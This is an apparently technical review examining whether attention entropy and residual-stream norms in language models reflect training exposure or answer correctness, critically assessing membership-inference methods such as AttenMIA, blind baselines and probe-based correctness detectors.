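*Membership inference* is the task of deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. It tests the link between exposure and attention more directly than popularity does. Some developers have published their training data, so researchers can label each text as seen or unseen instead of estimating exposure from page views. They can also compare texts within one domain, such as Wikipedia articles that the model did and did not train on.

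A membership test scores each text and classifies it as seen if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's *loss*, which is low when the model gives the actual words high probabilities. Besides the AUROC, researchers report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that only 1 percent of unseen texts pass, then measure what percentage of seen texts pass, which would also be 1 percent with random guessing. This rate matters to anyone trying to show that a developer used a particular text, because a test with many false alarms would be weak evidence.

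### How AttenMIA works

AttenMIA, the method from Zaree and colleagues, is based on two hypotheses. Attention should change more consistently from layer to layer on training text than on unseen text. Small edits should also disturb attention more on training text, because the edited text is no longer the one the model memorised.

A preliminary measurement fits the idea that a model's attention is sharper on text it saw in training. On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages, the attention of Meta's OPT-6.7B was more concentrated in every layer when it processed seen passages than unseen ones, although the difference was small in some layers. For texts of equal length, more concentrated attention means lower attention entropy. But AttenMIA's classifier uses features that describe how attention changes, not how concentrated it is, so a high AUROC for AttenMIA does not show that seen texts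 have low entropy.

The *transitional features* compare each head's attention weights with those of the head that has the same number in the next layer. Three of them measure the correlation between the two sets of weights, the size of the difference, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two more use the average position that a token attends to:

cᵢ = Σⱼ j · aᵢⱼ

If half of a token's attention weight is on position 1 and half is on position 9, the weighted average position is 5. If all the weight is on position 9 in the next layer's head, the average moves by 4. The features are the mean and variance of these movements over all tokens.

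Head numbering is arbitrary, so head 5 in one layer has no special connection with head 5 in the next. Comparing same-numbered heads can still help a classifier, because the pairs are the same for every text. But a high correlation may only mean that both heads have an attention sink on the first token.

The *perturbation features* measure how much each head's attention changes after one of three edits: dropping a few tokens, replacing some with unrelated ones, or putting an unrelated unseen text in front. Zaree and colleagues first report larger shifts for seen texts, but later write that seen texts "tend to maintain more stable attention concentration" than unseen ones. This inconsistency does not affect the classifier's scores, because the classifier learns the direction of the difference from examples, but it leaves the explanation for those scores unclear.

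The classifier is a small neural network trained on texts labelled as seen or unseen in the language model's training. Zaree and colleagues divided the texts into five parts, trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five. For a language model with 24 layers of 16 heads, the network receives 1,840 transitional features or 1,152 perturbation features, whereas a loss-based test uses a single number and no labelled examples. With so many features and labelled examples, the network can learn any consistent difference between the two groups of texts, whether or not the language model's training caused it.

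### AttenMIA's results

Zaree and colleagues tested models with 1.4 to 66 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-NeoX, OPT and Llama families. The table gives results for Pythia 6.9B on WikiMIA. ReCaLL, the best of the older methods, measures how much the probability of a text changes when an unseen text precedes it.

| Method | AUROC, 32 tokens | True-positive rate at 1% false positives, 32 tokens | AUROC, 128 tokens | True-positive rate at 1% false positives, 128 tokens |
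|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.636 | 6.1% | 0.650 | 3.0% |
| ReCaLL | 0.916 | 28.5% | 0.926 | 33.3% |
| AttenMIA, transitional | 0.989 | 86.4% | 0.928 | 39.8% |
| AttenMIA, perturbation | 0.982 | 66.0% | 0.915 | 17.5% |

The transitional features do better than the perturbation features here, and their advantage over ReCaLL is large only on the short passages.

The order is reversed on a second benchmark, MIMIR, which uses seen and unseen texts from seven parts of the Pile. For Pythia 1.4B, the perturbation features had an average AUROC of 0.85 over the seven parts, against 0.76 for the transitional features and 0.69 for perplexity, which ranks texts in the same order as loss. Each kind of edit alone reached only 0.77, so the advantage comes from combining the three. On medical papers, every layer of Pythia 1.4B held some signal, and using all 24 together worked best.

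Zaree and colleagues also report that individual attention heads separate seen from unseen program code better than loss does. They measured the separation with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The best head reached 0.704, compared with 0.532 for loss. However, that head was the best of several hundred, while loss is a single score, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to look good by chance.

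### Classifiers that never consult the model

If seen and unseen texts differ in date, topic or format, a classifier can separate them without using the language model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes such "blind" classifiers for eight published benchmarks, and they outperformed the best reported membership test on every one.

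WikiMIA's seen passages come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its unseen passages from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das and colleagues searched each passage for dates and classified it as seen if none was later than 2022. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, this identified 52.3 percent of the seen passages, compared with 43.2 percent for the best membership test at the time. A classifier based only on which words occurred identified 94.7 percent. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that an updated version, WikiMIA-24, probably has the same weakness because only the cut-off date changed.

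Seen and unseen texts can still differ in recognizable ways when their dates are closely matched. One benchmark took seen scientific papers from February 2023 and unseen ones from March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a label used for submissions to a computer-vision conference. Another benchmark used old books from Project Gutenberg and restricted both groups to the same years of publication. But the website changed the format of its introductory notes, including a file extension from .htm to .html, between the times the two groups were collected. A blind classifier used such details to identify 55.1 percent of the seen books at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for the best membership test.

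The same objection applies to AttenMIA's results on WikiMIA. A passage about an event in 2023 contains names and dates that rarely or never appeared together in an older model's training data, and attention depends on the words in the passage. OPT-6.7B's sharper attention on seen passages could therefore reflect familiarity with older events rather than exposure to those exact passages. Zaree and colleagues report no blind classifier for comparison, and they measure true-positive rates at a stricter threshold than Das and colleagues used for their 94.7 percent, so we cannot tell which method would separate the passages better.

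### AttenMIA on the Pile

Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers split one collection at random into training and test texts, such as the Pythia models trained on the Pile. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, had tested five methods on such texts and introduced the MIMIR benchmark. Across models with up to 12 billion parameters, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.6 except on program code.

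Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Large models are usually trained on each text only about once, and their tests worked better on models trained on the same data several times. Unseen texts also share many phrases with training texts. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia text occur somewhere in the training data, compared with 76.9 percent for program code.

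MIMIR draws on the same collection, but it also has filtered versions that exclude unseen texts with too much overlap with the training texts. According to *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), one version allows at most 20 percent of a text's seven-word sequences to occur in the training texts. This filter makes the task easier because it selects unseen texts that are unlike the training data. Zaree and colleagues do not state which version they used, so it is unclear whether AttenMIA works on a random split. The table compares their AUROCs for Pythia 1.4B with those that Duan and colleagues obtained from loss on texts drawn without this filter.

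| Part of the Pile | Average overlap | Loss, Duan and colleagues | Perplexity, Zaree and colleagues | AttenMIA, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code (GitHub) | 76.9% | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Mathematics exercises | 72.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 41.0% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 39.3% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Wikipedia | 32.5% | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
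| Discussions (HackerNews) | – | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | – | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Loss and perplexity rank texts identically, so the third and fourth columns should nearly agree if both groups used similar texts. But the perplexity scores are much higher in most rows. Duan and colleagues used a version of Pythia trained on data without duplicates, but this cannot explain the gap, because Zaree and colleagues got the same 0.86 for program code with that version.

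A filter would explain it. In the five rows with an overlap figure, the gap is largest for mathematics and program code, where a 20 percent limit on overlap would exclude most ordinary texts, and smallest for Wikipedia. The reported true-positive rates also suggest that mathematics texts were scarce. For most parts of the Pile, the rates for perplexity are multiples of 0.4 percent, as they would be with 250 seen texts, but for mathematics they are multiples of 1/89, which suggests only 89 seen texts. If there were also only 89 unseen texts, a single false alarm would put the false-positive rate above the 1 percent limit.

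AttenMIA's near-perfect scores on program code and mathematics are therefore weak evidence that attention reveals exposure. The web pages are a fairer test, because perplexity separates seen from unseen pages almost as poorly as it separates the groups in a random split. On the web pages, AttenMIA had an AUROC of 0.66 and identified only 3.7 percent of seen pages at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Its trained classifier may have detected a weak trace of exposure, or some other slight difference between the two groups. Running a blind classifier on the same pages would help to show which.

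AttenMIA also did about equally well on the version of Pythia trained without duplicates, with an AUROC of 0.99 on program code for both versions. Zaree and colleagues conclude that removing duplicates is a poor defence against their method. But if the classifier detects memorisation, fewer repetitions should leave a weaker trace. We would also expect the unchanged score if the classifier detects differences between the training and unseen texts.

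Even a very weak trace could be useful for judging a whole collection. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when a test combines many documents. If a score has an AUROC of 0.52 for single texts, and the scores are independent and normally distributed, comparing averages over 1,000 texts would raise the AUROC to about 0.94. But averaging also magnifies slight differences in topic or format, so the two collections would need to match even more closely.

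### Excess separability

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes a way to separate the effect of exposure from differences between texts, using the residual stream instead of attention. The aim is to find out whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions, which would inflate its score. At each layer, the method tests whether a probe can distinguish the suspect questions from comparable unseen ones. The probe reads the model's vectors before the answer appears, because later vectors could reveal whether the model treats the answer as correct. In that case, the probe would detect competence on the questions, which is what prior exposure is supposed to explain.

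A second classifier, the *nuisance control*, tries to make the same distinction without anything the model could have memorised about the questions. It receives the average token vector before the first layer, short character sequences, simple features such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities from another language model that has not seen the questions. Excess separability at layer ℓ is the difference between the two accuracies:

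Δ(ℓ) = accuracy of the probe at layer ℓ − accuracy of the nuisance control

If the probe is right 60 percent of the time and the control 58 percent, the excess is 2 percentage points.

In simulations, however, Braun found that this difference is unreliable. Adding features to the control made it less accurate, because it had more to estimate from the same number of texts, and this made the probe seem better by comparison. The test wrongly reported exposure in 3 percent of simulated cases with no exposure when there were 96 features, and in 99 percent when there were 1,200.

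The revised test therefore asks how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. It gives each layer a weight w(ℓ), with all weights summing to zero, so that the accuracy of the control cancels out. It also subtracts a *placebo* accuracy, which comes from training probes to separate two groups of unseen texts that differ on the surface:

T = Σ w(ℓ) · (accuracy at layer ℓ − placebo accuracy at layer ℓ)

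If T is higher than the values produced by randomly relabelling the texts, that would suggest the model has seen the suspect questions. Without the placebo, a difference in wording that becomes easier to detect in later layers could look like evidence of exposure.

Braun has tried the procedure on real models, but it has not detected exposure in any of them. On WikiMIA, the nuisance control alone classified about 86 percent of texts correctly, so the procedure was inconclusive. On training and validation texts from the Pile, the control's accuracy was close to chance, and the test found no sign of exposure in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters.

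Braun also used a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had deliberately trained on a random half of a benchmark about everyday physical knowledge. The training data contained 7 copies of the questions in one version and 50 in another. One of four tests, on the version with only 7 copies, gave a p-value of 0.0075, which would normally count as evidence of exposure. But the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for uncertainty in the placebo accuracy.

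These results are consistent with an *exposure floor*, a minimum number of repetitions needed for a text to leave a detectable trace in a model's activations. Braun proposes to test for one by training small models on 0 to 32 copies of the same questions, but has not yet done so. The existing tests cannot locate such a floor because they cover a few small models, and the weights in T would cancel a trace that was equally strong in all layers.

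Results from an earlier activation probe, which Braun cites, also suggest that any trace of one or two exposures is weak. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. When the seen and unseen questions came from the same benchmarks, it reached only 0.540 for questions a model had seen once and 0.519 for questions seen twice.

### Seen texts, memorised texts and familiar domains

A model's training data can cover a domain well without including a particular text from it. The average unseen program file in the Pile test set shares more than three quarters of its seven-word sequences with the training data, so much of it would be familiar to the model. The training data may also include one unusual text from a domain that they otherwise hardly cover. Membership inference within a single domain does not compare domains, so even a perfect result would not show that attention is sharper in common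 domains than in rare ones.

When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in texts the model had seen in training, the membership tests classified the edited versions as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. The edited texts kept their domain and nearly all their wording and meaning, so the tests measure something much narrower than familiarity with a kind of text.

Most seen texts are not memorised either. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, prompted 20 models from six families with 32-token excerpts from their own training data and counted a sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly. The memorised share was nearly 10 percent in StarCoder, a family trained on program code, and up to 100 times lower in the first OLMo models.

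They also added random noise to the vectors in the first layer. In later layers, attention returned towards its undisturbed pattern, but less fully for memorised sequences than for others. This resembles the second hypothesis behind AttenMIA, that edits disturb attention more on seen text. But both groups of sequences came from the training data, so exposure alone cannot explain the difference. Attention that is more sensitive to noise may be a sign of exact memorisation, which affects only a minority of seen texts.

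Another test of AttenMIA also involved memorisation more than exposure. Zaree and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 14,000 short openings from web pages and compared each continuation with the original page. AttenMIA's score correlated at 0.48 with the similarity between the two, compared with 0.32 for the best older score. These correlations cover only the 1,000 most similar and 1,000 least similar continuations, which tends to make a relationship look stronger. The paper gives two examples, an alphabetical list of countries and standard text from a website's help page. Both kinds of text occur on many pages, so a model could reproduce them without having seen the particular page.

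### Raw norms in different model families

Chen, Han and Miyao adjusted the noise to each model's residual norm because first-layer norms differed greatly between model families. StarCoder and Pythia had large norms, especially StarCoder 7B, and OpenLLaMA had the smallest. The three generations of OLMo had similar norms.

These differences do not match how much the models memorise. StarCoder had large norms and the highest rate of memorisation, but the first OLMo models, not OpenLLaMA, had the lowest rate. We also would not expect the size of a norm to mean the same thing in different models, since each model normalises its vectors before using them.

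A norm of 20 in one model and 10 in another therefore doesn't show that the first model has learned a text better. Ratios within one model and layer, such as the 5 percent difference between names in Llama 3 8B, avoid this problem.

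## Predicting correct answers from attention entropy and norms

Low attention entropy often goes with correct answers, but the link varies between models and between attention heads. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) tested the link on five models and five sets of questions. A score that averaged over all heads ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 74 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to chance. The evidence on residual norms is less direct, because it mainly concerns how intensively a model reasons.

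### Gradient-stable heads

Ostmeier and colleagues use the order-2 Rényi entropy of a token's attention weights:

H₂ = −log Σⱼ aⱼ²

Order-2 entropy depends more on the largest weights than Shannon entropy does. Four weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.386 nats by either formula. Weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an order-2 entropy of 0.315 nats and a Shannon entropy of 0.588 nats.

The researchers chose this version because it measures how easily a head's attention would change. If training slightly raises the score of token j, the weight on that token changes at a rate of aⱼ(1 − aⱼ). Adding up these rates over all tokens gives

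T = Σⱼ aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) = 1 − Σⱼ aⱼ² = 1 − exp(−H₂)

T is 0.75 for the four even weights and 0.27 for the uneven ones. A *gradient-stable* head has a low T, so a small change in its scores would hardly change its attention. The method, HeadEntropy, averages T over the tokens of a question, a chain of reasoning or an answer.

Ostmeier and colleagues suggest that correct answers depend on associations that training has reinforced, and that the attention patterns carrying these associations have settled. Under this hypothesis, an answer is less likely to have a basis in the training data if further training would still change the attention pattern behind it.

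But any head with one dominant weight has a low T, including an idle head that attends to the first token, so a low T does not show that training has settled anything. For a head with 0.94 of its weight on the first token and 0.006 on each of ten others, T is only 0.12. The researchers note that the size of a real training update depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they did not measure. Training can also reinforce false associations, so association-driven errors may look as settled as correct answers.

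Ostmeier and colleagues tested part of the hypothesis on OLMo-2-1B, using five checkpoints saved during training. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, together with the correct answers. They picked the 10 percent of examples whose correct answers had gained the most probability since the previous checkpoint. At every step, T fell further on these examples than on the middle 80 percent.

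This comparison is stronger than most because the text and its length stay the same while the model learns. But the effect was very small, at 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and appeared in only one direction. For the tenth of examples with the worst change in the probability of the right answer, T changed about as much as for the middle group. If T followed knowledge closely, we would expect it to rise when that probability falls.

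### Averaging over all heads

The main experiment used Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 4 12B. Ostmeier and colleagues decided in advance to treat higher entropy as a sign of error, so they could not pick whichever direction worked best afterwards. The table gives AUROCs for separating correct from wrong answers, averaged over the models.

| Questions | Attention entropy (T), averaged over heads | Output entropy | Confidence stated by the model |
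|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 0.693 | 0.609 | 0.657 |
| HotpotQA, combining facts from several passages | 0.668 | 0.657 | 0.621 |
| MedMCQA, medical multiple choice | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| FEVER, checking claims | 0.632 | 0.578 | 0.619 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 0.879 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Average | 0.736 | 0.646 | 0.655 |

Attention entropy had the highest average of the seven scores that needed no training. On TriviaQA and FEVER, though, a score based on how much attention goes to the prompt instead of the generated text did slightly better.

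The differences between models are larger. The average over heads had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.82 for the Qwen3 models, 0.733 for Gemma and 0.536 for Llama. Output entropy reached an AUROC of 0.723 on Llama, so its errors were detectable in other ways. Llama was the only one of the five models that did not write out its reasoning before answering. Ostmeier and colleagues do not settle why its score was low.

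Unfinished answers may explain part of the pattern. The models could generate at most 768 tokens, and the researchers removed cut-off answers from their classifiers' training data but not from the test data. A cut-off response often doesn't state a final answer, so it counts as wrong. On MedMCQA, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 505 tokens of reasoning and answered 39 percent of questions correctly, compared with 50 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Frequent cut-offs could produce such a result.

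Attention entropy tends to rise with the length of a text, so it may partly detect answers that are long or unfinished. This would help it most on models that write out their reasoning. Ostmeier and colleagues did not include answer length among the nine methods they used for comparison, so their results do not rule this out. In the study by Wang and colleagues, average entropy hardly separated right from wrong answers to school science questions.

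### Differences between heads

Ostmeier and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, which gives each head its own weight:

P(correct) = σ(b + Σₖ βₖTₖ)

Here Tₖ is the average T of head k, βₖ is its learned weight, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average AUROC was 0.867, almost the same as the 0.868 of a probe on the last layer's vectors. On a different dataset, the classifier's AUROC fell by 0.131, to about the level of the plain average, so the learned weights were useful only for the kind of question used in training.

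The paper also claims that the plain average does as well as a probe trained on the vectors and then applied to a new dataset. This claim is uncertain because the paper gives that probe's AUROC as 0.739 in one place and 0.62 in another.

Low entropy probably does not go with correct answers in every head. For Llama 3.1 8B, the plain average was near chance, but the trained classifier reached 0.879 on TriviaQA, 0.858 on HotpotQA and 0.739 on MedMCQA. Some heads must therefore differ between right and wrong answers in ways that averaging hides. For example, if T is 0.1 lower in one head and 0.1 higher in another when the model answers correctly, the average over the two heads is the same for right and wrong answers, but a classifier that weights the heads separately can tell the answers apart.

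The researchers also calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each input moves a classifier's prediction. In OLMo-2-1B, the values were positive for some heads and negative for others. This difference is not conclusive on its own, because a classifier can give heads with similar entropies opposite weights that partly offset each other. Given the Llama results as well, though, lower entropy is unlikely to indicate a correct answer in every head.

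In OLMo, the heads with the highest entropy were the most predictive. This makes sense if many low-entropy heads are idle. In four of the models, the most informative heads tended to be between about a third of the way and just over halfway through the network.

The classifier's performance also depends on how the model generates its answers. Ostmeier and colleagues trained it on answers in which the model almost always chose the most probable token, then tested it on answers with more random choices. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, its AUROC changed by at most 0.05. On MedMCQA, it fell from 0.94 to 0.70 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.74 to 0.54 for Llama. The models' accuracy fell to 12 and 18 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The researchers attribute the drop in AUROC to these unreliable answers, but an error detector would be most useful when answers are unreliable.

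### Rising entropy in answers to TruthfulQA

Attention entropy rose over the course of an answer in all four small models in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, whether output entropy rose or fell. The models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to give plausible but false answers. The table compares the first and last fifths of the generated text. The normalised values are rough estimates. Each is the entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens halfway through that fifth, with the number of tokens estimated from average prompt and answer lengths.

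| Model | Average answer length (tokens) | Attention entropy, first and last fifth | Normalised, approximate | Output entropy, first and last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 360 | 1.453, 2.119 | 0.33, 0.36 | 0.865, 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 133 | 2.053, 2.621 | 0.59, 0.53 | 0.508, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 26 | 1.766, 2.050 | 0.60, 0.56 | 0.528, 0.002 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 431 | 1.533, 2.248 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.245, 0.500 |

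Raw attention entropy rose most in the models with the longest answers. After the rough correction for length, it fell in two models, rose slightly in one and hardly changed in the other, so length may account for the general rise. The changes in output entropy don't match the changes in either raw or corrected attention entropy.

Two researchers judged whether each answer was truthful and agreed on 88 percent of them before discussing their differences. The paper relates each model's average entropy to its overall performance. It does not directly compare truthful and false answers from the same model, although these labels would have allowed it to.

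Gemma had the highest attention entropy and hallucinated most on the incorrect answers, while DeepSeek had the largest share of answers in the best category. Llama had the lowest attention entropy but was not the most truthful. A comparison of four models that also differ in design, training and answer length cannot establish that low entropy makes answers more truthful.

### Making attention sharper

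If focused attention caused better performance, sharpening a model's attention should help it. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Procedural Pretraining*, using very small transformers with two layers of four heads each. The model received 30 marker-value pairs, followed by one of the markers, and had to output the value paired with it.

Before training some models on the retrieval task, the researchers trained them on abstract sequences generated by simple rules. Initial training on balanced brackets raised retrieval accuracy from 10 to 98 percent. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens in the best type of initial training data.

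They then examined a model that had first been trained on another kind of sequence, which simulates adding items to a stack and removing them from the top. After training on the retrieval task, five of the model's eight heads had an attention entropy close to 0.8 nats, equivalent to an effective number of about 2 tokens in an input of 61. The other three had entropies of around 3.0 nats, equivalent to about 20 tokens.

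The sharp heads contained most of what the model had gained from practice. Jiang and colleagues copied the weights of only three heads from the practised model into a new one and trained it on the task. A model given the three lowest-entropy heads did as well as, and sometimes better than, one given all the attention weights, while a model given the three highest-entropy heads did about as well as one without any practice. The researchers chose the heads by entropy after training on the task, so part of the heads' sharpness may have come from learning the task.

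To test whether sharp attention was enough, Jiang and colleagues trained a model that had not practised on the retrieval task, with a penalty that pushed three of its heads towards an entropy of 0.8, the average of the three useful heads. Over ten runs with different random starts, this model performed substantially worse than the practised one. The researchers conclude that low entropy is a side effect of what the model learned during practice and does not cause the improvement.

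The penalty makes a head concentrate its attention but doesn't determine which tokens it attends to. To solve the task, a head has to find the earlier copy of the marker or the value after it, but it could satisfy the penalty equally well by attending to two irrelevant tokens. The penalty might hinder learning if it fixes a head on the wrong tokens too early.

This experiment shows that sharp attention is not sufficient for good performance, but not whether it is necessary. To test that, researchers would need to flatten the attention of the useful heads and check whether the model could still retrieve the values.

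### Sharper attention in a flood-depth model

Training can also sharpen attention in a layer that does not help with the task. In *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery*, Fuad and Qian (2026) trained Llama 3.2 11B Vision, which accepts images and text, to estimate the depth of floodwater around vehicles. Eight of its layers use *cross-attention*, in which text tokens attend to image patches.

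Fuad and Qian compared the model before and after this training on 480 synthetic images showing depths of 5 to 40 centimetres. At each cross-attention layer, they measured attention entropy and trained a linear probe to predict the depth from the model's vectors. They scored the probe by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average depth, and negative for predictions worse than that guess.

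| Layer | Change in attention entropy | R² of the probe before training | R² after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.039 | −0.301 | −0.317 |
| 8 | −0.116 | −0.322 | −0.270 |
| 13 | −0.304 | −0.333 | −0.324 |
| 18 | −0.248 | −0.305 | −0.355 |
| 23 | −0.129 | −0.259 | 0.513 |
| 28 | −0.201 | −0.200 | 0.559 |
| 33 | −0.027 | −0.232 | 0.553 |
| 38 | +0.088 | −0.305 | 0.551 |

Entropy fell most in layer 13, where the probe could not predict depth before or after training. In layer 38, attention became slightly more spread out, yet the probe accounted for 55 percent of the variation in depth. On average, entropy fell more than twice as much in the four layers where the probe could not predict depth as in the four where it could.

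Layer 13 may hold information about depth that the linear probe missed. A more complex probe might find it, and 480 images are few for training a probe on vectors with thousands of coordinates. But when Fuad and Qian blocked layer 13 in the trained model, the average error fell by 0.55 centimetres, so the layer was making the estimates slightly worse even though it had become more focused.

Fuad and Qian nevertheless count falling entropy as one of five signs that a layer is important. Their combined score ranks layer 13 sixth of the eight, which they attribute to the drop in entropy and large changes in its vectors. They left layer 13 out of the layers they selected for more efficient training.

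In a separate experiment, they gave the original model seven prompts for the same images. Its attention stayed on roughly the same parts of the vehicle and waterline, while the average error ranged from 14 to 45 centimetres across the six prompts that produced estimates. The correlation between attention and error was only 0.032. This figure is weak evidence because several of the experiment's average attention entropies are negative, which is impossible for Shannon entropy and suggests a calculation error. The entropies in the comparison of layers do not have this problem.

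### Squared norm as the energy of features

The case for residual norms as a sign of competence starts from reasoning. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, argue that a longer vector shows more intensive reasoning. Their argument uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to describe a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a *feature*, and ideally it stands for one recognisable property of the text. If zᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction, then

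x ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Squaring the length of this sum gives

‖Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² = ΣᵢΣⱼ zᵢzⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)

If every direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, the terms with different i and j are zero. The squared norm of x is then approximately the sum of the squared feature strengths, which Zhang and colleagues call the total feature energy. For example, two such features with strengths 3 and 4 give a vector of length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5².

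This lemma depends on two assumptions. First, the autoencoder must reproduce each vector closely. If its error is at most ε, the squared norm and the feature energy can differ by

2ε‖x‖ + 3ε²

in addition to any error from overlapping directions. For a vector of length 100 and an error of 10, this comes to 2,300, or 23 percent of the squared norm.

Second, the feature directions must be nearly at right angles. They cannot all be exactly at right angles, because the dictionary has many more directions than the vector has coordinates. Small overlaps can add up. If 50 equally strong features are active and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.05, the overlaps contribute about 2.5 times as much to the squared norm as the feature energy does. In practice, some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel.

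The lemma also treats all features alike, so a vector could be long because of features for legal vocabulary or French grammar. To connect the norm with reasoning, Zhang and colleagues compare responses in which a model writes out its reasoning with direct answers to the same questions. They assume that both responses share a base vector, and that reasoning adds another vector at nearly right angles to it. Under this assumption, reasoning makes the total longer. For example, adding (0, 4) to a base of (3, 0) increases the norm from 3 to 5. But if reasoning added (−1, 2), which points partly against the base, the result would be (2, 2), with a norm of 2.83.

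Zhang and colleagues report that measurements on real models support their assumptions closely enough. However, their theorem concerns the norm of a response's average vector, while their experiments average the norms of the individual vectors. These can differ considerably. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have a norm of 5, but their average, (3, 0), has a norm of 3.

### Norms during reasoning

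Zhang and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and selected the features that became most active when the model reasoned. In three Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B, the strength of these features had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the residual norm. Feature strength correlated negatively with attention entropy in the Qwen3 models (−0.51 to −0.54) but hardly at all in Llama (0.02).

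The high correlation for norms is not very surprising, because norms and feature strengths would both rise through the layers even if reasoning had no special effect on the norm. Norms grow with depth on almost any text. An autoencoder also tends to give larger feature strengths for longer vectors, since doubling a vector roughly doubles the strengths needed to reproduce it.

Comparing reasoning with direct answers avoids this problem because the comparison can be made at a single layer. In Qwen3-8B, norms at layer 34 were consistently higher when the model reasoned. Qwen3-4B showed the same difference across its layers, with the largest gap in the late ones. But the two kinds of response also differ in length, wording and style. Tokens with especially high norms in late layers included words such as "if" and "but", which are more common in written-out reasoning than in short answers.

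The norm also correlated positively with output entropy, at 0.52 to 0.67 in the last quarter of the layers. In these models, long vectors therefore tend to occur where the next token is less certain. This may reflect difficult steps in an argument, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but it makes a long vector a poor sign of a confident prediction.

In Qwen3-8B, the total norm per response was much higher on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on easier tests. This also suggests that large norms don't mark the domains a model handles best. However, the total adds up the norms of all tokens, so longer responses to hard questions could produce this difference without any change in the typical norm.

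Zhang and colleagues state that their methods measure a model's "internal deliberation intensity rather than absolute factual correctness", so a model can score high on these measures and still answer incorrectly.

### Changing norms during generation

Zhang and colleagues tested whether long vectors matter for reasoning by multiplying some vectors by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers. In Qwen3-14B, shrinking the longest vectors severely reduced accuracy, even when it affected only a small share of tokens. Shrinking the same number of randomly chosen vectors reduced accuracy much less.

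This shows that tokens with long vectors matter to the model's output, but not that they matter because their vectors are long. Words that direct an argument could matter more than other words whatever their norms. Shrinking a vector also makes it easier for later updates to change its direction. A perpendicular update that would have turned the original vector by 6 degrees turns the shrunken one by about 45, so the intervention lets later layers overwrite much of what earlier layers had built up.

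The researchers also used norms to guide three methods for improving answers, none of which requires further training:

- *Layer repetition* runs a layer again when a token's norm is unusually high for the current response.
- *State steering* stores earlier vectors with high norms and adds the most similar one to the current vector when another peak occurs.
- *Response selection* generates several answers and chooses the one with the largest total norm over the later two thirds of the layers.

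Across all benchmarks, the average relative improvement was 4.51 percent, and on difficult reasoning tasks such as AIME it was 9.13 percent. For a model that solved half the problems, these gains would raise accuracy to 52.3 or 54.6 percent, respectively.

The gains are evidence that the methods are useful, but they do not establish that the norm identifies good reasoning. Layer repetition adds computation, which might help at other tokens too. Response selection favours long answers because it adds up norms over every token. If two answers have the same average norm, one with 600 tokens scores 50 percent higher than one with 400. Response selection provides evidence that the norm identifies good reasoning only if it also does better than choosing the longest answer.

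### What a norm can mean after normalisation

Each block receives a normalised copy of the residual vector, so a large norm cannot affect the block's computation directly. The norm matters only relative to the size of later updates, so multiplying a token's residual vector and every later update to it by 10 would not change the model's output.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training produces long vectors because strongly favouring the correct next token requires them. They base this on image classifiers, where a longer vector can increase the score of the correct class. The explanation does not apply as easily to Qwen3 and Llama, which normalise the final vector before the unembedding. Norm also correlates positively with output entropy, but we would expect a negative correlation if longer vectors made the model more certain.

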